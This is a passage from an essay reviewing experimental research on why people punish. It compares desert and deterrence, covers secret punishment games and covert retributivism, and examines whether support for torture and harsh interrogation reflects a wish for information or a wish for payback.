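It is hard to infer someone's reasons for a punishment from the punishment alone. A judge who gives a man five years in prison for dumping toxic waste may want to deter others, to stop him from dumping more, or to give him the punishment he deserves, and prison serves all of these purposes. Asking the judge may not help, because most people agree with every respectable reason for punishment that a researcher offers them. Psychologists have therefore looked indirectly for the reasons that actually influence people, by changing the facts of a case and seeing which changes affect the sentence. Other researchers have since used the same method to study harsh interrogation.

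### Changing the facts of the case

Suppose two embezzlers steal the same amount in the same way. One sends the money to underpaid factory workers overseas, and the other gambles it away. Someone who punishes according to desert should be harsher on the gambler. Now suppose the police catch half of the people who commit one kind of fraud, but only a tenth of those who commit another. Someone who punishes to deter should want a longer sentence for the second kind, because would-be offenders discount the penalty by their chance of escaping it. A one-year sentence for the first kind amounts to six months on average, and it would take a five-year sentence for the second kind to produce the same average.

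Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, based three experiments on this difference, all with Princeton University students. In the first, 336 students each read one short case and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied what the offender deserved by changing either the crime (embezzlement or illegal dumping of toxic waste) or the embezzler's motive. They varied the case for deterrence by changing either how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would receive.

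| Average severity (1 to 7) | Less deserving of punishment | More deserving of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker case for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Stronger case for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The students wanted much heavier punishment for offenders who deserved it more. The difference was about 1.3 points, equivalent to going from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. How much an offender deserved punishment accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in severity, while the case for deterrence made no significant difference.

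Participants in the first experiment might have missed the details about detection and publicity, so in the second, with 329 students, the researchers made the contrasts stronger and checked whether the students noticed them. They did, rating the publicity at 5.4 out of 7 on average in one version and 2.3 in the other, and seeing an equally clear difference in how likely the offender was to get caught. Neither fact affected the sentences they chose, while desert now accounted for 39 per cent of the variation. The researchers also told 138 other students how toxic dumping had changed since legislators wrote the law ten years earlier. If the dumping now did more harm, 21 per cent more of them wanted to increase the sentence. If it had become more common, only 5 per cent more did, which was not a significant difference.

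### Comparing sentences with stated reasons

In the third experiment, 351 students read about an embezzlement at a company that had not yet identified the culprit. They rated how much of its resources the company should spend on catching him and how much on preventing similar crimes, with 4 as the normal amount. Prevention averaged 5.5 and catching him 4.2, which suggests they cared more about the future. But they did not recommend spending more on prevention when the crime was hard to detect. They recommended spending slightly more when the embezzler had a selfish motive, which seems irrelevant to how much prevention a company needs. When they later sentenced him, the punishment again depended on his motive and not on how hard the crime was to detect.

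Carlsmith and colleagues describe these students as having "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory", which is only partly right. The students did favour spending on prevention, but when asked directly which philosophy of punishment they supported, they rated desert at 5.4 and deterrence at 4.7. They openly supported desert, but they also claimed to value deterrence and then sentenced as if it were irrelevant.

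Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a wider gap in nationally representative samples. In a study of 133 people, sentences again depended on what offenders deserved, but the reasons people gave did not correlate with how retributively they had punished. In another, 125 people approved of laws designed to deter and called them fair in the abstract, but often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied. One policy in his materials would expel any pupil who broke a school's drug rules, whatever the type or quantity of the drug. Read literally, it covers a pupil who brings a headache pill to school. A parent might vote for the policy to send a firm message about drugs, then object to that pupil's expulsion.

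So retribution isn't always the harsher motive. In the second Princeton experiment, 96 of the students sentenced the same offender three times, first as they saw fit and then once from each philosophy. Their sentences averaged 3.8 in severity at first, 3.7 when they aimed at desert and 4.8 when they aimed at deterrence. Desert sets a limit, because a punishment can exceed what a person deserves, whereas someone thinking loosely about deterrence can always suppose that a harsher penalty would deter slightly better. An official who wants retribution but talks about deterrence may therefore defend a harsher penalty than if she had openly asked what the offender deserved.

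### Punishing someone in secret

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) recreated the war criminal's secret punishment on a small scale in a laboratory at the University of Zurich.

Their game had three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each started with 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever he received by a number from two to six, and he then chose whether to send back nothing, a quarter or half. In some rounds he chose how much to return to the punisher, who was the victim if he kept everything. In other rounds he chose how much to return to the bystander, and the punisher only observed. In each round, a computer decided what the other player got back. Finally, the punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any of it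 on reducing the trustee's earnings, paying 10 centimes for every 20 he took away.

In open rounds, the trustee later learned whether the punisher had punished him. In hidden rounds he got no such message, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much money had come in or how much the computer had sent back. The 111 punishers, all men, had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. Each played 54 rounds against different people, and the experimenters paid out one round at random, so any decision to punish might cost real money.

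Both victims and observers often paid to punish selfish trustees in the hidden rounds. Punishers who cared only about deterrence would have treated selfish and fair trustees alike in those rounds. The effect of the trustee's selfishness on how much victims spent was d = 0.74 in hidden rounds and 0.99 in open ones. For observers, it was 0.47 in hidden rounds, just short of statistical significance, and 0.70 in open ones. Selfishness did significantly affect whether observers punished in secret at all. Crockett and colleagues conclude that people will pay for retribution alone, and that they also value letting the wrongdoer know about the punishment.

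A victim might also punish because he resents anyone who ends up richer than he is. To test this, the researchers had the computer make the selfish choice for the trustee in some rounds. Punishers took less from the trustee in those rounds than when he had chosen to keep the money himself, so they were responding at least partly to the wrong he had done.

Victims spent more than observers on secret punishment when the trustee had deliberately kept everything (d = 0.52), but the two groups spent similar amounts when the computer had kept everything. Observers had suffered no wrong, so their secret punishment is fairly clearly retribution, while the extra amount that victims spent looks like revenge. Hechler and Kessler (2022), in *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment*, also found that victims punish more harshly than third parties, though both groups responded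 to bad intentions and unequal outcomes.

After the game, the punishers rated their own motives on a five-point scale. They gave deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly did spend more on open than on hidden punishment (r = 0.42). But retribution ratings were unrelated to how much people spent on secretly punishing deliberate selfishness (r = 0.02), or to anything else they did. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into this motive or not want to admit it.

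This result is less secure than the finding about the men's behaviour. The published statistics imply that the correlations come from about 45 of the 111 men, and the difference between the correlations only just reached significance. Few of the men admitted to much retribution, so there was also little variation in their answers, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022), in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, found a similar pattern when 308 people read descriptions of offences. Those who reported a deterrence motive were more inclined to punish, but those who reported a retributive motive were not. Yet making the punishment more visible to others had no effect, although visibility should matter for deterrence. Making the offence more serious increased every kind of punishment they measured.

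### Is punishment a message?

In most experiments on punishment, the offender knows that someone has punished him. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, argue that this makes the results ambiguous. People might punish to tell the wrongdoer something, such as that he has behaved badly, rather than because they think he deserves to suffer. This is a serious objection to the Princeton experiments, because someone who wants to condemn a crime would also impose heavier sentences for worse crimes and ignore the detection rate.

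This objection is weaker against the hidden rounds in Zurich, where the punisher could not tell the trustee anything. *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, by Rehren and Zisman, also lists the work of Nadelhoffer and colleagues among several studies in which retribution mattered more than communication. But the punishers in Zurich spent more when the trustee would find out, perhaps to teach him a lesson, express disapproval or hurt his feelings.

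Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, separated some of these possibilities. They paired people online to share a tedious task, moving 50 sliders on a screen for a fixed payment. One person in each pair, the allocator, divided the work and gave their partner 40 or 45 of the sliders. The partner did not know that the researchers had prevented the allocator from choosing a fairer division. The partner then learned that both of them would get a surprise bonus of a dollar, and could leave the allocator's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents, at no cost to themselves.

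When the allocator would never hear about the cut, 63 per cent of the partners still made one, with 43 per cent choosing the severe cut and 20 per cent the moderate one. In another group, the moderate cut came with a note explaining that the allocator had lost the money for treating a partner unfairly. There, 41 per cent chose the moderate cut and about 25 per cent the severe one. So some people who would otherwise have punished severely were willing to do less harm if they could explain why. A note that mentioned the cut without giving a reason had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Molnar and colleagues see this as evidence that the partners did not simply want to make the allocator suffer.

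They also argue that deterrence cannot explain why people wanted to send the explanation, though the two aims can be hard to separate in practice. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without making the offender worse off to work as well as one that does make the offender worse off. Someone who says she wants to "send a message" may want to condemn an act, prevent the next one, or both.

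The 63 per cent who cut the bonus in secret were not sending a message, but they may have been evening up the rewards after an unfair division of labour. Molnar and colleagues had no equivalent of the Zurich computer rounds to rule this out. The two experiments suggest that many people will harm a wrongdoer without telling him, and that some of them would accept a milder punishment if they could tell him what he had done. Neither experiment involved more than a few francs or dollars, so it is hard to know whether a grieving parent or an angry government would accept the same exchange.

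### Harsh treatment with an excuse

People who want to punish more harshly than their society allows might do so if they have a respectable excuse. Fincher and Tetlock (2015), in *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity*, call this covert retributivism, and they tested it with a method from research on racial and sex discrimination.

The researchers asked American online workers to imagine that they were judges sentencing a man for the rape and torture of a seven-year-old girl. Some participants compared prisons on one feature at a time. When the only difference was that inmates in one prison suffered brutal beatings and occasional rapes, 82 per cent chose the less violent prison. The others had to choose between two prisons that differed in five ways. Prison A was cheaper and more of its inmates earned a school qualification, while Prison B was more secure and had a slightly lower reoffending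 rate. The researchers had adjusted these four features beforehand so that people liked the two prisons about equally. They then told half of this group that A was the violent prison and the other half that B was.

Whichever prison was violent, 68 per cent of these participants chose it, although a dislike of violence should have made it less popular. Only 5 per cent of those who chose the violent prison gave violence as their main reason. Most people who chose prison A cited its cost and most who chose prison B cited its security, but which prison the majority preferred had depended on where the beatings took place.

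Fincher and Tetlock can show this only for the group as a whole. About half of the participants would presumably have chosen the violent prison even if violence had made no difference to them, and a person who cites cost may be telling the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the motive influenced some participants, but not which ones. The same problem arises in judging a single official.

People seemed to rely on the excuse less when there was even a slight suggestion that they were being watched. In a follow-up study, 223 students chose between two methods of executing a man who had murdered ten children, one more painful than the other. Before some of them explained their choice, a research assistant turned on a webcam, which the students knew was not recording. These students were more likely to give the pain as their reason. In another study, students chose between the two prisons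 on a web page headed by a detail from a modernist painting. When the detail included a pair of eyes, 42 per cent chose the violent prison, compared with 69 per cent when it did not. If painted eyes really change choices this much, ordinary accountability should change them more, but the effect is surprisingly large and needs replicating. The paper also has some numerical errors. In two of the studies, the groups add up to more people than the stated total (311 instead of 300, and 225 instead of 206).

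Fincher and Tetlock also asked whether people would reconsider a harsh choice after learning that the courts made mistakes. They asked 422 online workers, most of them in India, to choose a punishment for child rape. In the open version, participants could add a severe beating to the prison term. In the deniable version, they chose between the two prisons, one of which exposed inmates to equally severe beatings. Participants then heard either that 21 per cent of convicted people were innocent or that 42 per cent of acquitted people were guilty, and chose again.

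| Version and news | Switched from violent to non-violent | Switched from non-violent to violent |
|---|---|---|
| Open, innocent people convicted | 74% | 20% |
| Deniable, innocent people convicted | 40% | 35% |
| Open, guilty people acquitted | 29% | 86% |
| Deniable, guilty people acquitted | 35% | 71% |

In the open version, people responded to news of both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions. In the deniable version, news of wrongful acquittals made many harsher, but news of wrongful convictions did not make people clearly more lenient, since about as many switched in each direction. An earlier study with 242 people had a similar result when participants learned that the man they had just sentenced was innocent. Among those who had chosen violence, 90 per cent changed their minds about the next offender when the violence was open, compared with 42 per cent when it was deniable.

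Part of this has an innocent explanation, since someone who really chose a prison because it was cheap has no reason to change her mind when she hears about wrongful convictions. But she has no reason to change it when she hears about wrongful acquittals either, and 71 per cent of those who had chosen the non-violent prison changed their minds after hearing about those. Fincher and Tetlock attribute the difference to motivated reasoning. Such one-sided learning would be worrying in a minister, who might approve more strikes each time a bomber is missed but not fewer when a strike kills a family.

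However, the participants in these last two studies may not have had much to hide, since between 60 and 75 per cent of them chose the violent option at first, whether it was open or deniable. The same doubt arises from a smaller survey, in which Fincher and Tetlock asked 200 people about the girl's attacker. Fewer than one in ten would knowingly send him to a violent prison, but over 40 per cent would let the state beat him. These people apparently objected only to leaving the beating to other prisoners.

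### The death penalty without deterrence

Under the lesser-evil formula, someone who supports the death penalty only because it deters murder should stop supporting it if she learns that it doesn't, because it would then have no benefit to weigh against the harm. Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross examined this in a 1983 study of public opinion. According to Carlsmith and colleagues, deterrence was the reason people gave most often for supporting capital punishment, but supporters did not change their view in response to incontrovertible evidence that it fails to deter.

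This is good evidence that deterrence was not the only thing supporting their view. It does not show that they were insincere, because a person can believe both that murderers deserve to die and that executions save lives, and think that either reason is enough. Such a person may mention deterrence because it is more likely to persuade someone who disagrees with them about desert. Liu and Ditto's finding that moral views influence factual beliefs suggests that people may also come to believe in deterrence because they already approve of the death penalty. Researchers have no incontrovertible evidence on deterrence to show people, so respondents had to guess how they would react to it, and they may have guessed wrong.

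A 2012 experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund, which Rehren and Zisman review, tested people's reactions more directly. The researchers described a crime while ruling out the usual practical reasons for punishing it, then asked participants to recommend a sentence and defend it. Whenever participants appealed to a future benefit, the researchers reminded them that it did not apply. Most still recommended punishment, even though they admitted this and could not think of another reason. The study had only 47 participants, though, and not all of them ran out of reasons. Some may also have believed that guilty people simply ought to suffer and seen nothing further to explain.

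### Ignorance or disguise

People may ignore detection rates because they do not understand deterrence, not because they secretly want something else. The best evidence is from the Princeton students. Carlsmith and colleagues asked them to think like deterrence theorists and explained that a crime that is harder to detect needs a heavier penalty. The students then raised the sentence whether or not the crime was hard to detect. If people ignore detection rates even when they are trying to deter, ignoring them in an ordinary case is weak evidence that they are not trying to deter.

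Carlsmith and colleagues have a partial answer. Before the main experiments, they gave 117 Princeton students definitions of the two philosophies and asked which facts belonged to each. Sixty-eight per cent correctly matched detection rates to deterrence, and 76 per cent did so for publicity. So most students could see that these facts were relevant when asked, even if they did not think of it while sentencing. Their unprompted sentences were also almost the same as those they gave when aiming at desert, and clearly lighter than those they gave when aiming at deterrence.

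Carlsmith and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that people think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime and about desert when they sentence a particular person. A voter who wants longer sentences for insider trading because it is hard to detect might think it unfair to punish one trader more because others get away with it. If so, she is not being hypocritical, because she is answering a different question in each case.

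Critics have also questioned the other half of the method. Rehren and Zisman report that Goodwin and Benforado argued in 2015 that supposedly retributive facts, such as the magnitude of the harm and the offender's intent, also matter for deterrence, since a society has more reason to prevent serious crimes than trivial ones. Carlsmith and colleagues had addressed a similar objection in 2002 by pointing out that students punished the selfish embezzler more than the generous one, although the crime was the same. But the selfish embezzler, who stole to pay gambling debts, may also have seemed more likely to steal again, so a student who wanted to protect future employers could have given him the harsher sentence too.

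Rehren and Zisman studied which facts people asked for, rather than relying on the sentences they gave. They told 342 people in Britain that someone had committed a crime, such as arson or murder, and let them request five facts, one at a time, before deciding on a punishment. The first request scored five points, the second four, and so on, for a total of 15. Among participants with no special instructions, facts relevant to retribution scored 9.2 on average, those relevant to incapacitation, such as the risk of reoffending, scored 5.6, and those relevant to deterrence scored only 0.25. Researchers in German-speaking countries had reported the same preference for retributive facts in *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye* (2010).

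Telling people to think carefully did not change what they asked for, but they spent only about four seconds longer on each request. The authors also acknowledge that it takes more steps of reasoning to see why the frequency of arson matters than why the damage does. The score for incapacitation counts against the idea that people care only about the past, because these participants wanted to know whether the offender would do it again. They had almost no interest in how his sentence would affect anyone else.

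The way someone describes a crime can also change what people want from punishment. Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig (2020), in *Is It All About Retribution?*, wrote three versions of a story about a burglary, each with extra detail about either the break-in, the burglar or the neighbourhood. In their first experiment, 291 people chose among three responses, one for each purpose of punishment. Retribution was most popular among those who read more about the break-in, reforming or restraining the burglar among those who read more about him, and deterring others among those who read more about the neighbourhood. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but only the neighbourhood version had a significant effect on its own. A second experiment, with 366 people, also supported the prediction that the extra detail would affect which purpose people favoured. When another 270 people read all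 the details, they supported the three purposes about equally.

It is risky to describe people as retributive by nature, because participants in many experiments learn a lot about the crime and little else. The reason that moves a minister to punish might likewise depend on whether her briefing opens with the victims' names or with an analysis of how the group recruits. Twardawski and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Baron and Ritov in which people ignored the chance of detection until the researchers told them to consider what could go wrong if they did so. At least some of the insensitivity to deterrence is therefore an oversight that a good adviser could correct.

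However, ignorance cannot explain what happened in Zurich. People don't need a theory of deterrence to see that someone will learn nothing from a penalty he never hears about, and the punishers who paid for it had just passed a quiz on that point.

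## Torture: information or payback

Officials who defend torture almost never say that the prisoner deserves it, although a judge can say openly that a criminal deserves his sentence. The United Nations convention lists punishment as one of four purposes of torture, along with extracting confessions, getting information and coercing people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Governments that defend torture usually mention only information, and the American public seems to agree. In a newspaper article, *Hidden rationale for torture?*, the psychologist and legal scholar Avani Mehta Sood reports that 96 per cent of US respondents thought interrogators should use coercive techniques only to get information that could prevent future harm.

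Researchers can vary what a prisoner knows, and so how much information torture could yield, independently of what he has done and therefore deserves. This makes it easier to separate the stated reason for torture, getting information, from a retributive one. The experiments on punishment varied deterrence and desert in much the same way.

### The ticking-bomb argument

In the usual story, terrorists have hidden a nuclear device in a city and the police have caught one of them. The argument for torturing him has five premises:

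1. The device will soon kill thousands of innocent people unless the police disarm it.
2. The prisoner knows where it is and refuses to say.
3. If the police torture him, he will probably tell them in time.
4. They have no less harmful way to save those people, such as evacuating the city.
5. It is permissible to inflict a grave harm on one person when nothing less would prevent a far greater harm to others.

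The fifth premise is the lesser-evil principle, and the conclusion is that the police may torture him. The stakes are so high that it hardly matters how wide a margin the principle requires. McMahan (2008) points out in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case is designed so that a consequentialist and a threshold deontologist will both accept the torture.

In the story, the first three premises are certain or nearly so, but a real interrogator has to multiply probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the bomb exists, a 70 per cent chance that this prisoner knows where it is, a 40 per cent chance that torture gets the truth out of him in time and an 80 per cent chance that the police can then disarm it. The chance that torture prevents an explosion is about 20 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is about 2,000 if the bomb would kill 10,000 people, but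 only about two if it would kill ten.

The closest real cases involve kidnappers. Fried describes two from Germany in a review of Uwe Steinhoff's book *On the Ethics of Torture*. In the Mook case, police beat a kidnapper until he revealed where he had hidden a child in a wooden box, and they rescued the child. In the Daschner case, police threatened a kidnapper with torture and he told them where to find the boy. The boy was already dead, but the police had no way of knowing that when they made the threat.

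The five premises don't require the prisoner to have done anything wrong. McMahan shows this by supposing that the terrorist would talk sooner if the police tortured his small child in front of him. If that caused less suffering overall, a pure lesser-evil argument might require the police to torture the child. Most people find this appalling, so they must think the prisoner's guilt matters in a way the argument leaves out. They might think that he deserves to suffer, or that he has lost his claim to protection from this harm. Much of the dispute over the experiments is about which of these two views people hold.

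### What the prisoner did and what he knows

The best-known experiment is in Carlsmith and Sood's *The fine line between interrogation and retribution* (2009). They told a broad national sample of 246 American adults about Ahmad Farid, a fictional 26-year-old Afghan detained by American and allied forces on suspicion of terrorism. Some participants read that Farid had always been a goatherd. Others read that he was now a goatherd but had belonged to the insurgency years earlier and had killed coalition soldiers. Carlsmith and Sood also set the chance that interrogators could get useful intelligence from him at 5, 60 or 95 per cent. Participants then said whether he ought to be punished and how harshly interrogators should treat him, from mild questioning to waterboarding.

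Participants recommended significantly harsher treatment for the former insurgent at every level of probability, although raising the chance that the detainee had information from 5 to 95 per cent would make the expected benefit nineteen times as large if information were all that mattered. *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution* (2008), Carlsmith's commentary on a series of these experiments with about a thousand people, reports that answers about punishment and torture correlated at 0.65. Carlsmith describes the decision to torture as "largely independent" of whether Farid was likely to know anything.

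That description is probably too strong. *Cuing moral transcendence reduces support for torture* (Callaghan and Hansen, 2016) reports that people in the 2009 experiment did support harsher interrogation when the detainee was more likely to have information, but that whether he had killed made a substantially greater difference. A later chapter by the original researchers, *Aggressive Interrogation and Retributive Justice* (2012), likewise says only that people were more sensitive to his past than to the likelihood that he had information. The two facts are also hard to compare fairly, because a killing is more vivid than a percentage. The Princeton students who ignored detection rates even when trying to deter crime may have had similar trouble with numbers.

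Participants do not seem to have been harsher on a former insurgent because they thought harshness would work better on him. That would have been an innocent explanation, since an insurgent may seem more likely to know something useful, whatever percentage the researchers give. Carlsmith and Sood tested it with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating whether one factor affects another by way of a third. They found that Farid's past affected both the recommended severity and the desire to punish him through how moral he seemed, not through how effective people expected the interrogation to be.

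However, mediation analysis cannot establish the order of people's thoughts. Someone who has just recommended waterboarding a man has a reason to think badly of him. Harvard Magazine's *Torturers think victims expressing pain are guilty* describes an experiment by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which participants listened to a woman they had met apparently undergoing a painful ice-water treatment. The more pain she expressed, the guiltier they thought she was. People who heard only a recording thought her less guilty the more pain she expressed. Survey respondents are more like the people who heard the recording, so the first group's reaction may not explain much of Carlsmith and Sood's result. That reaction is more worrying in interrogators, who might take a prisoner's screams as a sign of guilt.

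The 96 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that anyone is inconsistent either. A person can believe that interrogators should use force only to get information and only on the guilty, and so treat the insurgent more harshly than the goatherd. But Sood also reports that people recommended significantly harsher interrogation of a man they judged immoral when they had been told there was no chance that he knew anything useful, which contradicts the principle, endorsed by almost everyone, that force should be used only to get information.

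### Effectiveness and alternatives

People pay some attention to the premises of the ticking-bomb argument. In a 2014 study, Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins surveyed hundreds of people online and tested the story's "hidden assumptions" by changing them one at a time. Jarrett (2014) summarises the study in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"*. Support for torture fell when participants learned that it was unlikely to work, or that interrogators had other methods available. One would expect both responses from someone making an honest lesser-evil judgement.

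But participants supported torture more when the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb, and not because they thought he was more likely to have information. Spino and Cummins concluded that people often endorse torture as punishment. Their evidence supports this better for the effect of being a terrorist than for the effect of planting the bomb, because the man who planted it is responsible for the threat the police are trying to stop, while a terrorist isn't necessarily responsible for that threat.

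A 2004 poll also found that people cared about information. More Americans supported torture when there was a strong chance that the detainee had crucial information than when the chance was modest. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), by the political scientist Ron Hassner, cites this poll and reports two survey experiments of his own. He asked American adults about a suspect who knew something about a future attack and would be more likely to cooperate if interrogators kept him awake. In the first survey, 76 per cent supported keeping him awake. Support was 74 per cent among those who also read that he would probably reveal nothing new but could help confirm the CIA's suspicions, and only 60 per cent among those who read instead that the interrogation might last a month.

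Confirming a suspicion about an attack can be very useful, so the small drop from 76 to 74 per cent is weak evidence that people don't care about results. The effect of duration is more informative. In the second survey, Hassner told supporters only after their first answer that the sleep deprivation would last a month, and overall support fell from 76 to 46 per cent. Of those who changed their minds, 61 per cent said that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep, while 34 per cent said that the information would come too late or be out of date. Many people who accept torture evidently still have a limit, and it has more to do with cruelty than with usefulness.

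Hassner then asked the people who still supported a month of sleep deprivation what would be most likely to turn them against it. Forty-nine per cent chose learning that the suspect was not a terrorist, 22 per cent that his information was vague, and 6 per cent that the attack would not happen soon. The last figure is surprising, since urgency is supposed to rule out slower, gentler methods. But respondents could pick only one answer, at the end of a series of questions that Hassner admits were loaded.

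### Wanting to punish and wanting to know

Callaghan and Hansen contrasted guilt and information more directly. Their 401 participants, from student and public samples, read about two detainees: Malik, who had no history of violence but probably knew about a planned attack, and Farid, who had a violent past but was unlikely to know anything useful. Participants marked which of 16 coercive techniques they considered appropriate for each man.

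Someone who wanted only information should have been harsher to Malik, but participants approved slightly more of the techniques for Farid (15.8 per cent) than for Malik (13.7 per cent). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about a third of one technique, and most people approved few techniques for either man. Participants also rated getting the truth from Farid as fairly important (6.1 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for Malik), so some may have doubted that he knew nothing.

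Before judging the detainees, participants had considered one of three moral stories, which Callaghan and Hansen chose to encourage increasingly principled thinking. The stories concerned an unwanted suitor, a red light on an empty road, and Jewish children escaping from the Nazis. People who read the third approved fewer techniques than people who read the first. The wish to punish and the wish for information also became less closely connected to support for torture:

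| Story read first | Correlation of coercive techniques with wanting to punish | Correlation of coercive techniques with wanting the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted suitor | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Red light | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Jewish children | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In all three groups, people's wish to punish the detainees predicted their support for torture better than their wish for the truth did. The comparison is somewhat biased against the wish for the truth, because the researchers measured it by asking how important it was to use "effective methods" to find out what each man knew. Someone who badly wants the truth and thinks torture produces lies would give a high rating and then reject every technique. The stories also differed in much more than their level of principle, since only the last involved genocide. Of the 734 people who began the study, 248 did not continue past the stories.

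*And if it doesn't work they deserve it anyway* (2023) reports three further studies that contrast similar detainees. Participants were again more willing to torture the violent man who was unlikely to be hiding anything than the non-violent man who probably was. This held whether the same people judged both men or different people judged each, so the result does not depend on a direct comparison. Punitive motives also predicted support for torture more strongly than informational ones. The paper opens with remarks Donald Trump made as a presidential candidate in 2015, which it presents as a rare example of a public figure defending torture mainly as punishment.

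These studies compare a violent man who lacks information with a non-violent man who has it, so they show which difference matters more to people. They cannot show how differently people would treat two equally informed men if only one had a violent past. Carlsmith and Sood's design can show this because it varies guilt and knowledge separately.

In *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, Liberman (2013) found that undergraduates who endorsed retribution as a principle of punishment were more likely to support torturing detainees, even after he controlled for party, ideology, humanitarian and security values, and beliefs about how well force works. Believing that force is effective therefore does not fully explain their support. But Liberman did not experimentally vary belief in retribution, so some other trait, such as a low opinion of prisoners generally, might lead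 people to support both retribution and torture.

### Why guilt might properly matter

So far, the evidence for a retributive motive is mostly that people are more willing to torture the guilty. McMahan's account of liability offers a different explanation. If a man has planted a bomb, it is his fault that either he or his intended victims will suffer, so McMahan argues that justice requires the harm to fall on him. He has forfeited his right not to be tortured if torture is a necessary and proportionate way to stop the bomb, and he can end the torture at any time by doing what he ought to do anyway.

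On this view, guilt should make a large difference. McMahan thinks it would be permissible in principle to torture the terrorist to save just one innocent person from equivalent torture, but wrong to torture the terrorist's child for the same purpose. A lesser-evil argument would forbid torturing even the terrorist in this case if it required the harm prevented to exceed the harm inflicted by any margin. A person who is harsher to the guilty may therefore be thinking about who should bear an unavoidable harm, without wanting payback. McMahan denies that anyone can deserve to be tortured, and he wants the law to ban torture without exception.

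Liability can also explain some of the apparent indifference to what the prisoner knows. McMahan imagines a captive whom bystanders filmed throwing a grenade into a bus full of schoolchildren, and whom police caught entering a restaurant with bombs under his coat. His captors have good reason to believe that his group is about to attack again and that he knows the plan. If he doesn't know it and they torture him, McMahan says, their mistake is his fault, because his own conduct has made his denials impossible to believe. An innocent man mistaken for a terrorist would have a much stronger complaint, so it can be reasonable to take a greater risk of error with the guilty man.

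Steinhoff reaches a similar conclusion from the right of self-defence, which he thinks can justify torture for information but never as punishment. He holds that a kidnapper or bomber continues his attack as long as he withholds the information that would stop it. According to Fried, Steinhoff adds that a low chance of success does not remove the right to resist, just as a woman with only a sharp pencil may use it against a rapist. Someone who agreed with Steinhoff might recommend the same treatment at a 5 per cent chance of success as at 95 per cent, without wanting revenge.

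In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Council, Kaufman rejects the idea that torture can be defensive, arguing that it uses a person as a means and that in practice it doesn't matter who is tortured as long as it produces the information. McMahan accepts that using an innocent person is worse than removing him as an obstacle, but doubts that this difference can protect someone who is culpable for the threat. Even if McMahan is wrong, ordinary people may sincerely reason as he does, and their sensitivity to guilt would then be a philosophical mistake rather than disguised revenge.

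There is some evidence that people are also less reluctant to harm the guilty in settings other than torture. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, a 2024 study, gave participants dilemmas in which they could sacrifice someone to help others. When that person was guilty rather than innocent, participants were much less averse to causing harm, but their concern for the overall outcome did not change significantly. This pattern fits the idea that guilt makes someone liable to harm, but it fits retribution equally well, since people also object less to harming someone they think deserves it.

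### Telling liability from retribution

Liability depends on a connection between the prisoner's wrong and the harm that torture is supposed to prevent. It also lasts only as long as hurting him can do some good. Retribution needs neither condition, so the two motives should lead to different judgements in some cases:

| The prisoner | If liability is the reason | If retribution is the reason |
|---|---|---|
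| Planted this bomb and knows where it is | Harsher than for an innocent person who knows | Harsher than for an innocent person who knows |
| Committed an unrelated murder and knows where it is | No harsher than for an innocent person who knows | Harsher than for an innocent person who knows |
| Planted this bomb but cannot help to find it | No reason to torture him | A reason remains |
| Has told the police everything | Stop | A reason to continue may remain |

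The first case cannot separate the motives, so Spino and Cummins's result about the man who planted the bomb is weak evidence of retribution. Carlsmith and Sood's Farid is closer to the second case. He killed soldiers years ago and now keeps goats, and nothing in the description makes him responsible for the next attack. His past may make him liable to punishment, but McMahan's argument for torturing a bomber does not obviously apply to him. A participant could reply that an old insurgent probably still helps his comrades. But if that were the main reason for treating him harshly, we would expect people to think he was more likely to give up information, and perceived effectiveness did not explain the result.

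Sood's finding about a prisoner with no chance of knowing anything is the closest to the third case and the strongest evidence of a retributive motive. Neither McMahan's argument nor Steinhoff's can justify torturing such a man for information. McMahan's argument about mistakes requires captors to have good reason to think that the prisoner knows something, and Steinhoff's woman with the pencil has at least a small chance of stopping her attacker. But sceptical participants might have read "no chance" as "probably not", since in real life nobody can be certain that a former insurgent knows nothing. The scale also began at mild questioning, so "significantly harsher" need not mean that people wanted to torture him.

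A better experiment would make the prisoner's ignorance easy to believe. For example, the police might learn that another member of the group moved the bomb after the prisoner's arrest, and that nobody has been able to contact him since. Participants who still wanted to hurt him could not be hoping to learn where the bomb was.

The fourth case would be even more revealing, because the police could disarm the bomb and confirm that he had told the truth. None of these studies asked whether interrogators should then stop. They also did not offer a choice between two methods equally likely to work, one much more painful than the other. The painful method would be a dominated option, and liability would give no reason to choose it. Fincher and Tetlock's participants often preferred the more violent of two prisons when they had an excuse, but they were sentencing a child rapist and had no information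 to gain. It would take a similar experiment on interrogation to find out how many people who defend torture as a way to get information want more pain than the information requires.

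## War and nuclear strikes: what surveys reveal about payback

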